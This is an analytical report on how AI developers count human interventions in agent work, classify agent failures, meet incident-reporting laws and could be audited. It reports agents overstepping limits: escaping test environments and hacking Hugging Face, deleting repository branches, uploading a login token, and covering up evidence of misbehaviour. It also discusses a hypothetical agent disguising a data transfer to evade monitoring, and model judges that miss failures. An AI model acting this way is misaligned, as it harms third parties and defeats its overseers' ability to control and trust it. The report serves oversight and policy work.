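Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. If the bookkeeper answers "no, keep that folder", the answer redirects the agent just as an interruption would. A developer could therefore reduce interruptions by training its agent to ask more questions. That may well be an improvement,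 but the agent would still rely on the person's judgment.

### Why people interrupted Claude Code

Anthropic's study covers late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own product. Other companies also build agents on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic receives their requests one at a time and cannot reliably group them into sessions. People may also review those agents' work in systems that Anthropic cannot see. The findings on interruptions therefore come only from Claude Code, which is used overwhelmingly for software engineering.

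Anthropic's post lists three ways for a turn to end (Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts) but does not formally define an interruption. By that description, a user who lets Claude finish and then says the work is wrong has not interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users could often wait for Claude to finish before correcting it. It is also unclear whether refusing a permission request counted as an interruption.

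Claude examined each of the 500,000 sampled interruptions along with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons. Anthropic did not calculate a failure rate from these groups. The table shows what the rate would be under a narrow rule, which does not count ambiguous interruptions as failures, and a broad rule, which does.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | Failure under the narrow rule? | Failure under the broad rule? |
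|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | No | Yes |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Yes | Yes |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No | No |
| The requirements changed | 5% | No | No |
| Reasons not listed | 32% | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic listed only common reasons, and their shares add up to 68%, so the last row assumes that each interruption belongs to one group. On that assumption, failures account for at least 17% of interruptions under the narrow rule and at least 49% under the broad one. If all the unlisted reasons were also failures, the broad figure would be 81%.

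Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because the published label combines slow agents with "excessive" ones. A slow agent wastes time, but an excessive one may be doing things nobody asked for, which matters far more for safety.

Anthropic derived these groups from the data, whereas the experts who recoded suicidal events for the FDA used definitions written in advance. Anthropic's method is better at finding unexpected reasons for interruptions but worse for tracking change, because a second study might produce different groups even if people interrupted for the same reasons.

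Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new users did, and they also let it work without asking permission more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of experience.

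Comparisons of interruption rates also depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per session. In a hypothetical example, a new user gives an agent 60 short instructions in a session and interrupts 5% of the resulting turns, or three turns. An experienced user does the same work with 20 longer instructions and interrupts 9% of the turns, or 1.8 on average. The experienced user's rate per turn is almost double the new user's, but their rate per session is 40% lower.

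The average number of interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions alone could mean that staff had stopped checking, so the higher success rate makes the improvement more believable. But Claude classified which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded, and a result that someone repaired the next day might still have counted as a success.

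### What OpenAI means by "unaided"

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI measured something closer to a failure rate. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate before it decides, to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. The post does not define an intervention.

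Those tasks count as successes if the work only has to get done. More than half of them would no longer count if the agent had to do it alone, so a success rate of, say, 60% would fall below 30%.

OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, since guessing would be worse, but it raises the measured success rate if failures are harder to confirm than successes. For example, working code may be easy to confirm by running it, while a subtly wrong analysis may show no sign of the error that the classifier could detect.

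OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. The method may differ from the one used in September. A made-up set of 100 tasks shows how much any such figure depends on what counts as help.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks. They finish 46 with no further message from a person and 20 after someone steps in, but in eight of those 20 the person only answered a question from the agent. They fail at 24, and the outcome of the other ten is uncertain. Researchers later repair six of the 46 results that had seemed finished.

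| Rule | Unaided successes | Tasks counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any later message counts as help | 46 | 100 | 46% |
| Answering the agent's question does not count as help | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Answers do not count, and uncertain outcomes are left out | 54 | 90 | 60% |
| Any later message counts, and so do later repairs | 40 | 100 | 40% |

All four rules are defensible. The strictest would be the most useful for judging whether the agents could work without people, but it requires the company to know what happened to the results after the session ended.

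The mix of tasks can also change the figure. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model. With equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. With four checks for every coding task, the same agents would have a rate of 68%.

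There is some evidence of a shift in that direction. OpenAI's September post notes that the use of agents to monitor runs and give technical help had grown notably since January. Grouping tasks by length does not remove the effect of this shift, since a two-hour check and a two-hour coding task fall in the same group. Agents probably still improved a good deal between March and October, because only a very large change in the mix of tasks could have doubled the rate by itself. Separate rates for each kind of task in both months would show how much of the rise came from better agents.

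OpenAI had a stake in these measurements because it used them in the September post to announce that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. But it also reported how often the agents still needed steering, which it could have left out if it only wanted to look good.

### When does an AI "lead" the work?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Claude worked under human supervision, and a task could still count as led by Claude if a person watched and corrected the work. OpenAI's 46% excludes tasks in which people helped, so comparing the two percentages can't show which company's agents need less help.

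Whether the person or Claude leads a session can depend on whether "leading" means deciding what to do or doing most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a classifier to credit each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, about what to do, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, about how to do it. Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions, which averages to 55% if both count equally. The sessions cover Claude Code use in general and are not a sample of Anthropic's research.

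A threshold can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a company has 100 projects of equal size, and Claude counts as leading a project once it does more than half of the work. In February, Claude does 45% of the work on 25 projects and very little on the rest. By August, its share has risen to 55% on those 25 and stayed the same on the others. The proportion of projects led by Claude has gone from zero to 25%, but its average share of all the work has risen by only 2.5 percentage points. The actual change at Anthropic may have been much larger. Publishing Claude's average share of the work alongside the proportion of projects it led would show how large the change was.

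Outsiders can't yet check the figure. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one. METR, an outside evaluator, had wide access for its study of a related question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### A model that judges its own interventions

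Using a model to classify events has advantages besides speed. Users may prefer that no person reads their sessions. A model can also apply the same instructions to every event, whereas the accident coders in Ergai's study often disagreed with their own answers from two weeks earlier.

The judge may miss the same errors as the agent. If an agent deletes old invoices because it doesn't account for a firm's duty to keep them, a judge built on the same model may overlook that duty too. It could treat the deletion as sensible and code the user's intervention as "user preference". The failures that an agent is least able to detect are then the most likely to be missing from its record.

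A judge might also favor a model's work over a person's. Classifying an intervention often requires comparing what the agent was doing with what the person did instead, so a judge with this bias would record too few failures.

A developer could test for this bias fairly easily by taking sessions in which experts had already established who was right, and swapping the agent's and the person's versions in half of them before showing them all to the judge. A biased judge would keep choosing the version a model had written, even when the other was better.

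The known errors in Claude's judgments make Anthropic's agents look less independent than they are, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop as an upper bound. The same mistake would make human oversight look better than it is, and in a study of unaided work it would make the agents look less capable.

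Replacing the judge can also change the published number of failures when the agent has not changed. Suppose people intervene 200 times in a month, and 60 of these interventions follow real failures. A judge that detects 70% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other interventions will count 49 failures (42 + 7). If an updated judge detects only 60% of failures, it will count 43 (36 + 7) for the same interventions, a drop of 12%. A developer that upgrades its agent and its judge together can't tell how much of any change came from each unless it also runs the old judge on the new sessions.

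A rival company's model would be useful for checking the classifications because it is less likely to share all of the agent's weaknesses. But the two models may have been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement would be less reassuring than agreement between either model and a person who knows the job. People outside the company have had little chance to provide that human check. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic shared aggregated results but not raw conversations, so the researchers could not have recoded individual interruptions.

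### One log, two codebooks

In another invented case, the bookkeeper asks an agent to total last quarter's sales, leave the original files alone, and draft an email to the accountant. The bookkeeper intervenes three times.

- **A refusal.** The agent asks to rename the invoice files so that it can sort them by date. The bookkeeper says no.
- **An interruption.** The agent starts to include export sales in the total. The bookkeeper stops it and tells it to leave them out. The request had not mentioned exports, but last quarter's report, in the same folder, excludes them.
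- **A repair.** The agent counts one invoice twice. The bookkeeper notices the mistake in the draft email, corrects the total by hand and sends it.

One developer uses an *instruction codebook*. This developer counts interventions only if they happen while the agent is working or waiting for permission, and counts a failure if the agent did, or proposed to do, something the user had ruled out. Another developer uses an *outcome codebook*, which includes corrections made after the agent has finished and defines a failure as an intervention without which the result would have been wrong.

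| Intervention | Instruction codebook | Outcome codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Failure: the user had said to leave the files alone | No failure: new file names would not have changed the total |
| Interruption | No failure: the request did not mention exports | Failure: the total would have been wrong |
| Repair | Not counted: the agent had finished | Failure: the total was wrong |
| Failures / interventions counted | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |

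The outcome codebook gives twice as many failures as the other codebook, and no failure appears under both. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions went like this and the rest needed no intervention, a developer using the outcome codebook would publish a rate of 100 failures per thousand sessions, and a developer using the other would publish 50.

A codebook can produce a higher rate without being stricter overall. The instruction codebook is stricter about the refusal, which is appropriate if the main worry is an agent that ignores limits. Someone relying on the agent to do the accounts would care more about the other two events. A developer that wanted the lowest rate could choose the codebook that counts the fewest of its agent's usual mistakes.

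Anthropic also had to choose how to classify incidents in a log of agents' misbehavior that it kept for internal use. One agent deleted branches of code from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed all three incidents to its own models being too eager and taking initiative in ways the user had not intended. Someone more lenient could have classified the deleted branches under "unclear instruction".

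The two developers in the invented case could make their figures easier to compare by also publishing the number of refusals, interruptions and later repairs, counted before anyone decides their causes. Coders would seldom disagree about whether the bookkeeper had refused a request. The repair is harder to detect, because the developer would have to compare the agent's draft with the email the bookkeeper sent. If the repair had been the only intervention, a developer that didn't compare them would have recorded the session as an unaided success.

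## What do AI incident laws leave for the developer to classify?

AI developers can classify events in their internal logs as they like, but some laws now require them to report certain incidents to a government. Most of these laws require a report only after serious harm. A successful override prevents that harm, so the developer usually doesn't have to report it. Even when nobody intervenes, an incident may not meet the threshold for reporting. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California decided that its law had not required a report.

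### The rules and their triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
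- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The legislature deliberately emphasized harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

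New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The act also uses the term "critical safety incident", and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that some of the act's key definitions now match California's. Developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version kept a 72-hour deadline but lowered the fines and dropped third-party audits. Illinois has a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

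The EU has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must report an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

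Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must report serious incidents either way.

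| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Original start date August 2, 2026 | Voluntary, but the duty behind it is binding |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
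| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Annual report by a new state office | None required | None required for incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state | For breaching the duty, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

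In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect, even if it starts on schedule. For general-purpose models, the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under SB 53, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report an incident. A developer that files a report must explain why the incident qualifies but not why other incidents did not, so the state never sees the reasoning behind decisions not to report. If the developer later learns more, it may amend its report but does not have to. The European code is stricter and, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), requires updates every four weeks and a final report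 within 60 days after the incident ends.

### An employee stops a data transfer

In a hypothetical case, a company with customers in California and the EU answers support requests with an AI agent that runs on another company's frontier model. The agent starts a transfer of 200,000 customer records to an unapproved outside server. An employee notices and cuts the connection before any record leaves.

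| Rule | Is a report required? | Words to interpret first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not, unless the model deceived its developer | "Results in", "deceptive", "materially increased" |
| RAISE Act, from January | Probably the same answer | The same words, where the definitions match |
| Article 73 | Not unless the agent is a high-risk system, and then possibly | "Leads to", "causal link" |
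| Code of practice | Possibly | "Serious", "breach", "led to" |

The event does not meet SB 53's criteria for model weights or for death and injury, because it involved customer records and nobody was killed or injured. The employee's action may also help exclude it, because for a cyberattack or a theft, the definition of catastrophic risk covers only what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Evading a developer's control is covered separately, but the incident must still be on a catastrophic scale.

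An incident that causes no harm is reportable only if it involves deception. Suppose the agent had labeled the transfer as a routine backup. The model's developer would have to decide whether the label was a deception or a mistake, and whether it was aimed at the developer's own monitoring or only at the customer's. It would then have to decide whether one disguised transfer shows a material increase in the risk of catastrophe. One engineer could plausibly argue that a model that hid this transfer might hide something worse, and another that the label was an isolated error.

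The developer may also never hear about the transfer, since SB 53 does not require the developer's customer to report it to the developer. The employee could report it to the state as a member of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public.

Article 73 would probably not cover a customer support agent. If the same agent screened job applicants, its provider would have a harder decision, because fundamental rights in the EU include the protection of personal data. The provider could argue that the event led to no breach because the data was never transferred. A data protection lawyer might reply that the agent had already misused the records by gathering them for the transfer.

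The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that blames the customer for giving the agent too many permissions may conclude that there is no such link. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on these definitions includes misclassifications, downtime and unexpected behavior among its examples of an incident or malfunction. An unapproved transfer would easily qualify as unexpected behavior, but it is harder to determine whether any listed harm followed.

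The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It does not settle whether the breach happened when the agent used the records without permission, as a strict reader would say, or whether this was only a failed attempt. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open, so companies have some leeway.

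If the employee had been slower and all 200,000 records had leaked, the case for reporting would be stronger under both European rules. The answer under SB 53 would probably stay the same, because a leak of that size is unlikely to injure anyone or cost $1 billion.

### A real hack below the threshold

The Hugging Face hack was a similar test of SB 53, except that nobody stopped the models in time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was testing the two models internally when they reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these events triggered California's law, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state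 said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

An event below the threshold can still bring legal trouble. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Hugging Face might have made the hack public anyway, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer a less visible incident will know about the subpoena and the lawsuit.

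OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the proposal might cover the transfer the employee stopped. But the developer would then have to predict what would have happened without the employee, as Waymo did when it replayed its drivers' takeovers. If a firewall might have blocked the records anyway, two engineers could disagree about whether the agent "could" have exposed them.

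### What a count of harms measures

A rule triggered by harm combines two things in one number, how often agents do something dangerous and how often people stop them. Let D be the number of actions in a year that would cause reportable harm if nobody intervened, and let s be the share that people stop. Then

reports = D(1 − s)

Suppose agents take 1,000 such actions in a year and people stop 95% of them, which leaves 50 reports. The next year the agents take 2,000, but people stop 99%, which leaves 20. Reports have fallen by 60% while dangerous behavior has doubled. If the supervisors then tire and stop only 95% again, harmful events rise to 100, and the earlier reports would have given no warning.

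Twenty is still the right number for measuring how much harm AI did that year, but it is a poor guide to how much safety depends on people staying alert, which matters to anyone considering removing those people.

### Should developers report near misses?

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not, either through luck or because someone intervened. There are good reasons to leave near misses out of a mandatory reporting system. People interrupt agents so often that no state office could read a report on every case. Regulators can also check harm more reliably, since a developer cannot easily reclassify a death as a user preference.

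Confidentiality is a weaker reason for not requiring near-miss reports. Such a report may describe a weakness the developer hasn't fixed yet, and according to SB 53's findings, releasing incident reports could threaten public safety. But SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and it could do the same for near-miss reports. Fear of blame may be a greater obstacle. According to act legal, the European Commission has tried to reduce this fear by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

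The main argument for near-miss reporting is that warnings come before the damage. Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a missed warning before the 1974 crash near Dulles. There may have been similar warnings before the Hugging Face hack, since Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months. If OpenAI noticed any of this at the time, the state could have learned of it under a near-miss rule before the models reached another company.

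The volume problem looks solvable if the trigger is narrow and depends on recorded facts. A state could require a report whenever an agent tries to send personal data to an unapproved address or uses a password that nobody gave it. Engineers could find most of these events in their logs without predicting what would have happened next. They would still report some harmless mistakes and miss dangers that weren't on the list, so the state would need to revise it often. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the alternative is not learning about the stopped transfer.

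Under the European code, a company that reports a serious incident should also describe related patterns, which may include data on near misses. A company whose employees always intervene in time would have no serious incident report in which to include that data.

In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, but they are not yet law (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and companies it covers, but not of how it defines a critical safety incident.

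### Reports so far and shared categories

No agency seems to have published a count of incidents filed under any of these rules. The page for California's reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how developers and the public can file reports but gives no figures. The office's first yearly summary, which will be anonymized, is due from January 1, 2027. It may contain very little because the law covers few developers and few kinds of event.

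For now, outsiders must rely on what companies and officials choose to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of its models' behavior, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The governor's announcement cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The two figures do not conflict, because they cover different events and neither comes with rules for what counts as an incident.

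The OECD has tried to supply shared categories through its common reporting framework, published in 2025, which has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, including the harm and the system involved. The European Commission lists the framework among the initiatives that Article 73 reporting should align with. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The stopped transfer would fit that category, but SB 53 has no category for it unless the model deceived its developer.

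Shared criteria would make reports from different countries easier to combine, but they apply only after someone has decided to file a report. Two developers could adopt all 29 criteria and still publish very different totals if one reported every stopped data transfer as a hazard and the other reported only cases where data had left.

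## What would an independent audit of the classifications require?

An auditor would have to obtain the events that the developer coded as harmless and recode a sample of them, because the reported incidents alone don't show how many similar events the developer left out. No AI developer seems to have published such an audit, and the outside reviews that AI companies have allowed so far mostly dealt with other questions. Most of the methods already exist, though some steps are harder with AI agents. Experts used several of these methods when they recoded suicidal events in antidepressant trials with C-CASA.

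### From the log to an error rate

An audit of a published failure count would go in this order:

1. The developer keeps a complete log that nobody can edit afterward. It regularly gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an old entry.
2. The developer dates each version of its codebook and gives the auditor a copy before using it. Otherwise it could write the rules after seeing the month's events and choose the ones that produced the lowest count.
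3. The auditor draws a random sample that includes events the developer judged not reportable, since missing failures would be among them. The auditor also takes some events that the developer did code as failures, in case it counted too many.
4. Two people code each event separately, without seeing the developer's code or each other's. The auditor hides the date and the agent's version, and mixes the two kinds of event so that the coders cannot guess the original code.
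5. A third expert adjudicates the disagreements. The auditor records how often the first two coders agreed, along with kappa.
6. Whenever the codebook changes, the auditor has people code a set of old events under both versions. Apple could have done this in 2018.
7. The auditor publishes the error rate and its margin of uncertainty.

The fingerprint in the first step proves that nobody altered the log, but the log may have been incomplete from the start. An auditor could compare it with billing records, which show when customers used the agent. The auditor could also run some sessions as an ordinary customer, interrupt the agent, and check that every interruption appears in the log.

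The agent may be able to tamper with the log, and could erase a failure before anyone classifies it. In October 2026 the outside evaluator METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. It argued that companies should protect the tools that record what these systems do as carefully as their most critical security software.

Developers can also leave out events unintentionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An auditor who sampled only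 from the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found it.

An auditor also has to decide whether to judge the codebook or only how the developer applied it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A developer whose codebook excludes every precautionary takeover could pass a compliance review with no errors. The auditor should therefore also recode the sample under a codebook of its own and publish both results.

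### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose people intervene 10,000 times in a year and the developer codes 100 of these interventions as agent failures. The auditor samples 300 of the other 9,900 at random and finds six failures. At that 2% rate, the 9,900 would include about 198 failures. If the original 100 codes were all correct, the agent failed about 298 times and the developer counted about a third of those failures.

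Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for missed failures is wide, roughly 73 to 426. The lower limit comes from the failure share at which a sample of 300 would contain six or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit from the share at which it would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The true total could be anywhere from 173 to 526. The auditor can be confident that the published count is much too low, but cannot tell whether the true number is two or five times as high.

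The developer could describe the same result as 98% accuracy, since 294 of the 300 sampled events were not failures. The auditor should therefore also publish the share of all failures that the developer missed, which is about two-thirds.

Even if the auditor finds no failures in the 300 sampled events, the true count could be almost double the published one. If 99 of the 9,900 events (1%) were failures, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So at the usual 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 99 missed failures. To lower that limit to ten, the auditor would have to review nearly 2,600 events without finding a failure.

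The remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor divides the events into groups and samples more heavily from those where a missed failure is more likely or would matter more. Suppose the agent was trying to delete something, send data out or spend money in 900 of the 9,900 events. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 27 of those 900. The table compares the simple random sample with a stratified sample of the same size, assuming the auditor finds no failures in either.

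| Group | Random sample | Failures it could have missed | Stratified sample | Failures it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting, sending or spending (900 events) | 27 | Up to about 93 | 200 | Up to about 11 |
| Everything else (9,000 events) | 273 | Up to about 97 | 100 | Up to about 264 |

With the stratified sample, an auditor can be much more certain about the dangerous events but less certain about the rest. This is worthwhile if most of the rest concern wording or formatting. An auditor who wants a firm answer about both groups can review another 200 routine events, which would reduce the limit for the routine group to about 88.

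After the developer has handed over the log, the auditor should group events for sampling by recorded facts, such as the command the agent was about to run. If the groups followed the developer's own codes and the developer knew the sampling plan, it could put doubtful events under whichever code the auditor sampled least. The auditor could still take extra events from a code that shows signs of reclassification, such as a sudden jump in the number of events when the codebook changed.

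Even a few mistakes by the auditor's own coders can distort the estimate. If a coder wrongly calls 1% of harmless events failures, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms. That is half of the six failures in the example, and it would add about 99 false failures to the estimate. A second coder and an adjudicator should catch most of these mistakes.

### What is different about agents

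AI agents leave far more records than people can read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of the four.

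An audit therefore needs a random sample to estimate how often the developer makes ordinary classification mistakes, and a targeted search for rare and serious ones. This search will probably depend on a model, which may share the agent's blind spots. The auditor can test the model by drawing a random sample from the transcripts it did not flag and applying the same arithmetic as before.

Many of these records belong to customers. The bookkeeper's session might contain clients' names and bank details, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its own staff from reading the interruptions that Claude classified. Asking users for permission would help, but it might skew the sample, because people whose sessions went badly or embarrassed them might refuse more often. A developer could remove names and numbers before the coders read a session, as long as it kept the details they need to classify it.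 For example, without the folder name "Invoices 2019", the coders couldn't judge whether deleting that folder was a mistake.

Agents are also harder to replay than cars. Waymo could run its software again on recorded sensor data, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent may act differently each time. The websites and files it used may have changed too. An auditor would need the same version of the model, a saved copy of the agent's working environment, and many runs. Suppose the auditor replays the bookkeeper's case 20 times, and the agent asks for confirmation in 14 runs and tries to delete the folder without asking in six. These runs don't settle whether the bookkeeper's stop prevented a deletion or was unnecessary. The codebook therefore has to define how likely a mistake must be for the event to count as a failure. A 30% chance of deleting a firm's invoices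 should be more than enough.

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which is the most direct evidence of what they noticed, but it may be incomplete and not show the cause of a failure. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A coder could blame the misconfiguration, but would also have to blame the model if Claude had noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway. To help settle this, the auditor could repeat the test in a sealed environment with obvious signs that the target is real, and see whether the model stops. If the cause still isn't clear, the coder should record what the agent did and mark the cause as unknown.

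### What outside reviewers have checked

Two assessments of Anthropic that METR published in 2026 show how much access outsiders can get. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

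| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Recoding of human interventions | None reported | None reported |

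Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Reviewers who have only a developer's report can test its reasoning, but not the records behind it. If Anthropic had classified an agent's misbehavior as a user's unclear instruction, Jurkovic and colleagues probably couldn't have noticed. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that they reviewed covers automated monitoring, sandboxes and code review. Its table of contents lists nothing on how staff record why they overruled an agent.

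The November assessment went much deeper. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so METR could not reach a conclusion about that split.

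METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot judge it. METR wrote that this left the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

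METR questioned one classification that resembles a code chosen near a reporting threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private document's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

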